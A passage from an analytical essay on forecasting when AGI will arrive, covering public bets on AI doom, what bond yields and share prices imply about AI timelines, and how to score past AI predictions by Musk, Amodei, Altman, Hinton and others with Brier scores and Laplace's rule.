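| Real return per year | Caplan–Yudkowsky, 13 years | Caplan–Colbourn, about 3.5 years |
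|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 48% |
| 3% | 27% | 45% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 40% |

If both bettors care only about money, the pessimist should accept each bet if they put the chance of doom at or above the figure given, and Caplan should accept if he puts it at or below that figure. Caplan scoffs at the idea of doom, so his estimate is far below each figure.

Attributing the 43% to Yudkowsky would be a mistake. In the comments under Caplan's post, he said that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he had jokingly tried to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He added that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. For someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 6% above inflation, it is a cheap loan. Another reader thought that if Caplan lost money, the most likely reason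 would be that nobody remembered to settle the bet in 2030.

An older bet, which a reader described in the same comments, gives a much tighter bound. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived. Considering only the money, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought the chance of both happening was at most about 1%, or slightly more after interest. This implies that he thought people would be very unlikely to survive such AI, but it doesn't indicate when the AI will arrive.

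Caplan argues that people who truly expected doom would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and he has never met anyone who claims to do this. But it is hard to borrow that way. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, which concerns a separate prepaid bet, Colbourn wrote that the only loans he could get were backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. Another commenter objected that such bets also require collateral, so a campaigner would do better to donate his money directly than to lock up twice as much. Someone who sees a 40% chance of doom also sees a 60% chance of having to repay everything, so he could sensibly live within his means.

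### Whether betting improves the argument

Supporters of betting think it forces people to say what they mean. Wired wrote in 2002 that Long Bets was meant to bring money and accountability into public debate, where people remember the few predictions that came true and forget the rest. The Caplan–Barnett bet did roughly this. It turned a vague dispute over whether AI was overrated into one over six exams, and Caplan publicly changed his mind about GPT-4 when the grades came in. Alexander (2025) describes another bet, on whether AI could draw pictures from difficult descriptions. Several image generators fell short before ChatGPT-4o met the terms in June 2025. Because the standard was written down, neither side could declare victory on a picture that was merely impressive.

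The usual reply is that people bet on what they can judge, which may not be what they disagree about. The essayist Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander that the economy would stay basically normal through February 2029, because he considered AGI too fuzzy a term to settle a wager (quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*). Unemployment and GDP are easier to check, but if AGI arrived in 2028 and firms took years to adopt it, deBoer could win while being wrong about the technology. Similarly, one of Caplan's readers doubted that passing exams had any economic value except to students who cheat.

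Bettors who keep the question broad need a judge with wide discretion, as Marcus and Brundage do. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan is both bettor and judge. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether it plausibly has. This takes unusual trust, so strangers on an exchange could hardly trade on such terms.

People also select bets they expect to win. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted Barnett's offer, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan has argued that even ten straight wins almost certainly show superior judgement. But someone who only takes bets with a 95% chance of success will win 24 in a row 29% of the time, with no special insight beyond finding opponents. Caplan told readers that new technologies overpromise at least 95% of the time, and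 he bet accordingly. As a reader replied, anyone who always bets against new technology will usually win but will miss every invention that changes the world. A winning streak built that way is little help in judging a one-time question like AGI.

The stakes are often too small to make bettors careful. Caplan and Yudkowsky are betting $100 over 13 years, and a commenter on Kling's article noted that a bettor's shareholdings could easily gain or lose more than the stake if AI transformed the economy. A bettor can make the bet more informative by publishing a probability alongside the stakes, as Remmelt and Marcus did. Readers can then score that probability even if a badly written clause decides who gets paid.

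## Reading interest rates and share prices

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that bond markets contain an implicit forecast of advanced AI, because people who lend for decades have to consider what a dollar will be worth to them when the loan is repaid. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) Investors who expected such AI soon would demand a high real interest rate (the yearly return on a loan after inflation). In early 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood.

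*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of this post, defines transformative AI as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. A system could match a well-educated adult in most kinds of work without doing either, so bond yields are at best indirect evidence of when such a system will exist.

### Why riches or extinction should raise rates

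Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. If many people think this way, fewer of them lend and borrowers have to offer a higher rate. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

- r is the real interest rate over some period.
- ρ (rho) is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it.
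- γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, doubling their consumption halves the value of an extra dollar.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

If ρ = 1% and γ = 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone became certain of 10% growth, the rate would rise eight points to 11%. With 30% growth, it would be 31%. The standard estimates of γ that Chow and colleagues cite range from 0.5 to 5, so going from 2% to 10% growth could raise the rate by anywhere from four to forty points. Extinction risk raises ρ, and an extra 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one point to the rate.

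### When fast growth is only a possibility

Suppose investors see a 10% chance of 10% growth and a 90% chance of 2%. Average growth rises from 2% to 2.8%, so the rule adds 0.8 points to the real rate. This calculation assumes that investors ignore risk.

They probably do care about risk, because a dollar is worth most to them if growth turns out low. Chow and colleagues therefore subtract a term that increases with uncertainty about growth. Averaging the value of a future dollar across both outcomes, again with γ = 1, gives a rise of about 0.75 points on a one-year loan. The rise is only 0.3 points on a thirty-year loan if growth stays at the same rate throughout, whichever rate that is.

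The thirty-year figure is small because a bond keeps its full value in the nine cases out of ten where growth stays slow. A 10% chance of enormous wealth can't lower the bond's price by more than 10%, which over thirty years adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly yield. The same limit applies to a 10% chance of extinction. Even a 50% chance of either outcome adds no more than about 2.4 points.

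Real rates would therefore soar if investors were sure of transformative AI, but would rise only modestly if they thought it as likely as not. This limits the original argument a good deal, because low long-term rates are evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but investors may still consider it a serious possibility.

### Growth and real rates in past data

Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Most estimated real rates by subtracting an inflation forecast from nominal rates, but the forecast was based on past inflation and could be far from what lenders expected. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada whose payments rise with inflation. Higher real yields on these bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years.

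They treat this pattern as suggestive only, because the periods overlap. The American data run from 1999 to 2022, enough for only two separate decades. They therefore added surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and used patents as a source of news about growth that depends little on interest rates. Both confirmed the link. For mortality risk, they relied on existing research connecting it to how much people save. The June 2026 version of the paper again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries, according to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026).

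This is decent evidence about ordinary growth, where forecasts differ by a few percentage points. Applying it to growth of 30% is a long extrapolation, and Chow and colleagues describe two cases in which it would fail. People might care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', so they would be as keen to save as before if everyone got rich together. Or AI might create so many desirable new goods that an extra dollar stayed valuable. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

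### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi tested how US government bond yields respond to AI model releases. The first version of their paper covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, according to MIT Sloan. The 2026 revision covers 30, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, all by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it, and also used a window of 15 days either side. Starting before the release allows for leaks, since outside experts sometimes get a model before the public does.

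If a new model raises expected growth, yields should rise. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, so prices rose. (MIT Sloan's summary has this backwards.)

To check whether the falls could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they calculated that chance alone would produce movements this large about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one, so the result for the longer window is weak.

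They then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved earlier, as it did around 17 releases, or later, as it did around 13. The falls in yields were concentrated around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress. For those, the probability of falls this large arising by chance was under 1% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer. Yields did not move unusually around the other 13. The pattern held when any single date was removed, including 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

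Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a simple model in which one typical household sets all prices. In that model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the totals are 1.47 and 2.93 points, which they acknowledge may seem surprisingly large. For the yearly chance to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have put it at nearly 3% or more before ChatGPT appeared, which would be a remarkable belief for bond investors in 2022.

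The other interpretations they discuss allow good news about AI to lower yields:

- AI may enrich households that already save most of their income, and some of those savings go into safe bonds.
- People who hold bonds rather than shares may expect AI to leave them poorer, which gives them a reason to save.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose with Hanno Lustig.

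The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which is some evidence against the explanation based on government finances. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives a clue about the other two explanations. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. That would make sense if investors expect closed AI to concentrate wealth and open AI to spread it, though other explanations are possible.

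Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, and that their data can't show which interpretation of the falls in yields is right. The first conclusion is reasonable if the falls are real. But the falls could mean that investors expect AI to disappoint, or that they expect it to succeed and make a few people very rich, so the falls don't help date AGI.

### The rise in real rates since 2021

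Roytburg reports that real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. With γ = 1, a rise of three to four percentage points in expected growth would have the same effect, so someone who believes AGI is near could cite the higher rates as evidence.

Basil Halperin, one of the three who proposed the interest-rate test, put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75% on Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March. He called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. Real rates had been deeply negative during the pandemic, and he thought the rise since then probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Government deficits may also have contributed, because a government that borrows more may have to offer higher rates to attract enough lenders.

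AI may also be raising rates for reasons that have little to do with AGI. Halperin mentioned Meta's bond of about $27 billion and said borrowing for data centres was probably already pushing rates up. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan makes a similar case, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years, though he also blames an oil shock for some of the movement in bonds. Companies will borrow on this scale if they expect data centres to be profitable, even if nobody expects 30% growth.

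PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* argues instead that AI could lower real rates over the medium term, because worried households will save more and investors will expect healthier government finances. When bond professionals disagree about whether AI is pushing yields up or down, nobody can confidently infer an AGI date from overall yields.

Spending on AI gives a more optimistic picture. Sarma and colleagues regard capital investment as informed bets by people with money at stake. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology companies' investment plans and industry forecasts imply high expected growth, although with great uncertainty. Halperin suggests a boom like that of the late 1990s, which would reconcile the two markets because AI companies could earn a great deal even if growth stayed far below 30%.

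Halperin still held this view in September, after the declarations around GPT-6 Astra. He told Roytburg that every extra point of growth should add roughly a point to real rates. If investors believed Altman and Amodei's talk of 5%, 10% or higher growth, he argued, the effect would "swamp everything else" in the bond market, and it has not. His argument is stronger for growth of 10% or more than for 5%, which he had conceded on the podcast would be hard to detect in interest rates.

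### Shares after Huang's declaration

Huang declared on a Sunday that AGI had arrived, and American markets reopened on Tuesday 8 September after a holiday. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15% that day. SoftBank, a Japanese group with a large stake in OpenAI, rose 2%, and Nvidia fell 2%. Nvidia had also fallen 0.3% after Huang made a similar claim in March.

If traders had learned on Tuesday that AGI existed, Nvidia and CoreWeave should both have gained, since both sell computing power to AI companies. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the gains went to the companies most dependent on OpenAI, because Astra had given OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year. This is a judgement about which laboratory is ahead. He also said traders sell Nvidia to raise money for other stocks. His explanation fits the day's moves better than a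 change in beliefs about AGI does, but one day with several pieces of news isn't enough to prove it. In the larger sample of 30 releases, Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in either Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

Even a clear rise in share prices would be difficult to interpret. A share's value depends on future profits and on the interest rate used to convert them into today's money, and AGI could raise both. At a real rate of 3%, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth 74 cents now. At 11%, the rate in the earlier example when 10% growth is certain, it is worth 35 cents. The company's expected profit would have to more than double to keep its share price the same.

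AGI would also help some companies and ruin others. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts high share prices for firms that own AGI or sell what it needs, and low share prices for firms it can replace. Halperin notes that the two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, aren't yet listed on the stock market. He adds that competition could leave AI companies with low profits, and that extinction would make every share worthless.

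Some investors may buy AI shares because they fear AI. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) treats the shares as insurance for people whose work or other wealth AI might destroy. High share prices could then reflect fear as well as hope, and readers cannot derive an AGI date from either.

### Objections to the interest-rate test

Most buyers of government bonds probably have no opinion about AGI. Pension funds and foreign central banks hold them for safety or because rules require it. The usual reply is that a well-informed minority is enough to move prices, because prices depend on whoever is willing to trade. Chow and colleagues note that their result holds even if consumers are entirely short-sighted, as long as investors in financial markets look ahead. A minority has less influence on US government debt, because the market is so large that moving yields by several percentage points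 would take enormous sums. But if Andrews and Farboodi are right, some investors with enough money to move yields already respond to new models.

An investor who expects AGI soon and bets on higher rates also has to pay while she waits. She can borrow a thirty-year inflation-linked bond and sell it, hoping to buy it back later for less. If the real yield rises from 2.75% to 4% within a year, a bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about 28% of its price, and she keeps most of the difference. She can profit long before AGI arrives, because she only needs other investors to change their minds. But while yields stay the same, she owes the bond's owner its return and has to set money aside as security. She could also be right about AI and still lose, since yields fell around the very releases that looked like good news for AI progress.

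The objection about who receives the gains is the most serious, because it means AGI could lower interest rates instead of raising them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In the paper's model, growth jumps from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, and those who set the price of safe bonds may end up consuming less.

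Chow and colleagues address inequality with a standard model in which people can't insure their incomes. Rates in this model are lower overall but still rise just as much with growth. However, that result assumes that individual income risks don't move with the economy as a whole, and AI that replaced workers while raising output would break the assumption. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumed that each household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived. It found one-year rates of 10–16% instead of about 3%, whereas rates fall almost to zero in Maresca's later model of the same technology.

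Markets may also be wrong, which Chow and colleagues allowed for from the start. In February 2026 a viral essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described AI wiping out white-collar incomes, and share prices fell soon afterwards. Halperin took this as a sign of how forward-looking financial markets are. But he also doubted that the essay's economics made sense, so if the essay did cause the fall, investors sold because of a story he doubted. Bond investors have priced inflation and recessions many times, but they have no earlier case of transformative AI to learn from.

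### The probability that yields allow

A reader has to decide how much of the 2.75% yield is due to AI before converting it to a probability. The table shows the conversion under the standard theory, with γ = 1 and a constant yearly hazard. In the middle column, a dollar becomes worthless when transformative AI arrives, through extinction or limitless wealth. In the last column, growth jumps from 2% to 10% on arrival and stays there.

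| Part of the 2.75% yield due to AI | Chance of arrival by 2056, if dollars become worthless | Chance of arrival by 2056, if growth jumps to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 points | 14% | 22% |
| 1 point | 25% | 40% |
| 2 points | 45% | 66% |
| 3.5 points (the whole rise since the pandemic) | 65% | 88% |

Nobody can measure the first column. Halperin's explanation of the rise would put the true figure near the top of the table, but deficits, inflation policy and data-centre borrowing could easily mask a contribution from AI of half a point or a full point. Even attributing the whole rise to AI doesn't give a single date, because the median would be about 2046 if dollars become worthless and about the end of 2035 if growth jumps to 10%. If Maresca's 2026 model is right, the table doesn't apply.

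Yields can still be evidence against an extreme view. If investors as a group shared Amodei's estimate of a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years, and expected growth to jump to 10% as soon as it arrived, the thirty-year real yield should be about six points higher than it would be without AI. The yield was 2.75%, so its level without AI would have to be about −3.5%, well below even the pandemic low. Unless the standard theory is wrong about how AI affects rates, investors as a group don't hold both beliefs. They could still expect powerful AI by 2036 if they also expect it to change the economy slowly, so the yield doesn't support any particular date for AGI.

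## Scoring past predictions

Elon Musk was wrong that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. Prices and bond yields leave the date of AGI very uncertain, so a reader who hears his next date will want to know how reliable he is. His earlier predictions are the obvious evidence, but they are easy to misuse. A few missed deadlines or lucky hits picked from the news would make almost any forecaster look far worse or better than their full record.

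### What belongs in the record

A fair record includes every dated claim a speaker made on the subject, whether or not it flatters them. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong mentions that the AI predictions he was coding included his own from 2007, which gave 2207 as the date for AI. He counted it, although he no longer stood by it.

The grader should write down what would count as success before looking at what happened. When Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet on AGI by 2029, he drew up five tests and proposed that a system meeting any three would count. Because he was betting against AGI, his tests may be too strict, but he can't have fitted them to the result. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and it also states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three predictions as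 on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as open or too early to grade.

Each claim then counts as expired, pending or unjudgeable. The unjudgeable group can be large. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes an attempt to check 65 expert predictions about AI and law for 2025, which broke down into 141 claims. The claims had no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria, and many were so vague that they could hardly fail. Unjudgeable claims should stay on the list. Otherwise, someone who made forty vague predictions and one precise, correct one would appear to have a perfect record.

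A prediction can be scored even if its definition of AGI is odd. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a claim that a company called HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025, meaning an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as the person making the claim. Few people would accept that as AGI, but the claim was testable, and the verdict is "False".

### Why short forecasts fail first

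Suppose that in 2016 ten people predicted when human-level AI would arrive, with two choosing each of 2018, 2021, 2025, 2036 and 2046. By 2026, six of these predictions have expired. If no such AI exists, all six are wrong, and the score is zero out of six. The four later predictions can't be scored yet, so the score would be the same whether AGI was one year away or a hundred. It therefore doesn't help us judge whether 2036 is too early.

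Scoring claims as soon as the answer is clear creates a different distortion. Before 2030, a prediction that AI will do something by that year can only be proved right, and a prediction that it won't can only be proved wrong. If a sceptic makes ten predictions of the second kind and two have failed by 2026, his score is zero out of two, though he may finish with eight out of ten. The grader can avoid this by holding every result back until its deadline and comparing speakers only on claims that expire in the same period.

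### The Brier score

A count of hits and misses ignores how confident each forecast was, but the Brier score takes this into account. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 90% scores 0.9², or 0.81, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts.

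Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 30% likely. If she says 30%, she can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 90% to get attention, she can expect 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. Her expected score is lowest when she says 30%.

A probability forecast is never strictly right or wrong unless it is 0% or 100%, as AI Weather Quest's *Evaluation System*, the rules of a weather-forecasting competition, points out. Musk once gave Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, a 10% chance of achieving AGI, according to Briefly's *Grok 5 now has a 10% chance of becoming world's first AGI*. That forecast will score 0.01 if Grok 5 isn't AGI and 0.81 if it is, but only a long series of such forecasts could show whether he is well calibrated.

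Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. Forecasters therefore need to be compared on the same question, such as whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

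Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both write on AI risk, had made public numerical forecasts of this. So had the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 or lower |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

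All four did badly. A forecast of 50% would have earned a better score, 0.25. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability Christiano did and about seven times the superforecasters' figure, which is modest evidence that he understood this kind of progress better. It would take more questions to rule out luck.

### Discounting the next claim

Suppose a speaker has made four dated claims and missed every deadline. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a starting estimate for the fifth. After s successes in n attempts, the chance of success next time is (s + 1) / (n + 2), so no successes in four attempts gives one in six, or about 17%. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of failures doesn't produce an estimate of zero.

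The rule is crude, partly because it assumes the claims are alike and independent. If all four were deadlines for AGI, the misses overlap because the speaker was wrong about the same thing each time. The rule also starts everyone at 50%. A reader who thinks about one in five bold AI claims comes true on time might instead add one imaginary success and four imaginary failures, which gives a chance of one in nine.

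Laplace's rule can even move the reader's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose her other evidence gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of next year, and the speaker with four misses now predicts that it will. If she adopted the rule's 17%, she would more than triple her estimate because of a prediction from someone who had never been right.

A speaker's record is better used to estimate how often he announces imminent AGI when it isn't coming. If he did so in four of the past eight years, that false-alarm rate is about 50%. Even if he would certainly announce AGI when it was imminent, his announcement is only twice as likely when AGI is coming as when it isn't. It therefore raises a reader's estimate from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 10% (2 to 19). For a speaker who made one such claim in eight years, Laplace's rule puts the false-alarm rate at 20% (two in ten), and the same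 announcement would raise the reader's estimate from 5% to about 21%.

### Sixty years of predicted dates

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This claim was unusually clear, and it had failed by 1985. Alan Turing's better-known forecast, made in 1950, was that programs would fool about 30% of judges by 2000. None did by then, but GPT-4.5 later reached 73%, so scoring the forecast only as a miss leaves out that he was right about what machines would be able to do.

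*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the largest early attempt to score such dates. It started with 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the speaker assigned a 50% chance. Some cases needed judgement. For example, "within thirty years" could be a range, which gives a date 15 years away, or an end date, which gives 30.

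Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about these dates. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this theory because, of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the speaker's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. The second is that people always predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, near enough to attract interest but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. This theory fit the data better, as 21 of 62 supposed experts and 13 of 33 others chose dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

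The cluster alone doesn't prove that people were fooling themselves. Someone who believes human-level AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give a median date 20 years away. The fifteen failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all failed for the same reason, that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this to a spreadsheet error, which both of them accepted. The column they had read as "expert" apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then recounted by occupation:

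| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, probably because few people choose that work unless they think it can succeed soon. They may still be right, but their agreement with one another is less informative as a result.

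Public predictions may also be a poor guide to what a profession believes. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data, leaves out survey results for this reason, and also drops repeat predictions that one person made within ten years. A survey of computer scientists in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the known public forecasts from before 1980. It suggests that most of them, correctly, did not expect human-level AI by 2014, although people quote Simon's prediction instead.

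### Executives and sceptics under the same rules

Musk is a good test of the rule that every claim counts, because he has named several dates for different events. He suggested AGI by 2029, then moved his forecast for AI that surpasses human intelligence up to the end of 2025, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. In May 2026 he said that AI could exceed the total intelligence of humanity within five years, according to the Croatian news report *Musk kritizirao presudu u slučaju OpenAI* (tportal). Only the 2025 claim has expired, and his critics are right that it failed. His AGI score is therefore zero out of one, for which Laplace's rule gives a probability of one in three.

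Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. The newsletter ThinkAIPrompt quotes him as saying, about AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and adding that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The two claims have different deadlines and degrees of confidence.

*2025 in AI predictions* grades Amodei's 90% claim "False in the relevant sense" and dismisses the number of lines as a measure. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains that the counting method matters because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code, and the share depends on whether one-off scripts count. If engineers write all 1,000 lines of a product and an AI generates 9,000 lines of throwaway scripts, AI has written 90% of the code without writing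 any of the product. The natural reading of Amodei's claim is that it covers code across the industry, and on that reading the prediction was wrong.

Sam Altman's claim is harder to prove wrong. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, he wrote that the first AI agents *may* "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Software firms did use coding agents in 2025, so the first part arguably came true. Whether the second part did depends on how much change counts as material.

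The scores below use the ranges given earlier for phrases such as "could" and "likely", and at least 90% for flat assertions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made his prediction about radiologists in 2016.

| Claim | Deadline | Result | Probability implied | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed | 90–99% | 0.81–0.98 |
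| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed across the industry | 60–90% | 0.36–0.81 |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed | 5–30% | 0.00–0.09 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed | 40–60% | 0.16–0.36 |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed | 5–30% | 0.00–0.09 if missed, 0.49–0.90 if met |
| Marcus: no system solves more than four of his ten tasks | End of 2025 | Correct | 90–99% | 0.00–0.01 |

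A prediction that something "may" happen should lose few points if it doesn't. A reader who took Altman's sentence as a firm promise was wrong about 2025, but mainly because they misread it. If agents did join the workforce, "may" was far too weak, and Altman deserves a worse score than someone who said "probably".

Gary Marcus' correct claim belongs in the table for the same reason as Hinton's miss. Sceptics have also been wrong. Christiano put just 8% on the Olympiad, and Scott Alexander's opponent lost their bet about AI pictures. Bryan Caplan's doubts about AI's performance on his economics exams look weak, but the deadline is 2029, so his claim is still pending, as is Musk's 2029 date.

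The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a bolder sceptical prediction, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that luck limits how accurate any forecaster can be and that people are already near that limit. Early results supported them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus' professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In September 2026, however, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, Hindustan Times reported. That looks like parity, which their prediction allows. But because they set no deadline, later results could always prove them wrong. The prediction should count as pending until AI either pulls clearly ahead or stalls for some years.

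### How the AI Forecast Ledger grades

AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by 4 September. It counted one hit, the Olympiad medal, and four misses, by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman. It lists the criterion, archived evidence and a history of changes for each claim. Its score excludes open claims but is still biased towards short-term forecasts.

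The site's headline figure of 20% correct describes a selected set of predictions, not AI forecasts in general. The site says it logs the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and it has about one per speaker. None of the five settled claims came from a sceptic. Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away is listed but still pending.

The ledger's entry on Hinton tests a different claim from the one he made. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The ledger grades whether AI had displaced radiologists, and marks him wrong because their number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But AI could read scans better than radiologists while hospitals hired more of them to meet demand. Training also takes so long that their number would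 have kept rising for years even if every student had taken his advice. A proper test of his claim would compare the accuracy of AI and radiologists across the range of a radiologist's work in 2021. He would very probably fail that test too.

The most prominent figure in the same entry is 25.7% growth in the supply of radiologists from 2023 to 2055. This is a projection, so the ledger's grade is partly based on another forecast.

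Hinton's claim was added to the ledger in June 2026, five years after the deadline, so the criterion was set after the outcome was known. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, then checked the verdict blind, and they agreed. This check can catch a misread source but not a mistake in the criterion, because both models worked from it. Grok also comes from the company of Musk, whose predictions are among those graded in the ledger.

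The only hit listed in the ledger is Yudkowsky's prediction of the gold medal. He publicly gave it a probability of "at least 16%", so he may well have thought it would probably not happen. He did better than Christiano, but this would not count as a prediction that came true on a site that recorded probabilities.

AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 forecasts in mid-August. By 4 September, one about agents earning revenue was gone, and the number marked "on track" had risen from one to three. Neither change affected the score, but a record should keep withdrawn claims visible, because a grader who can remove claims can eventually choose the result.

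The site also runs a news feed, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which it keeps separate from the verdicts but links to particular claims. One item, linked to Altman's forecast, reports that the delivery company DoorDash received only several hundred orders from outside AI agents. Placing orders is different from joining the workforce, and the item appeared ten months after his deadline. Another item, linked to Amodei's claim, reports that merged code changes on GitHub tripled to 220 million a month. That figure combines code from people and agents, so it doesn't show what share AI writes.

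### The records of platforms and panels

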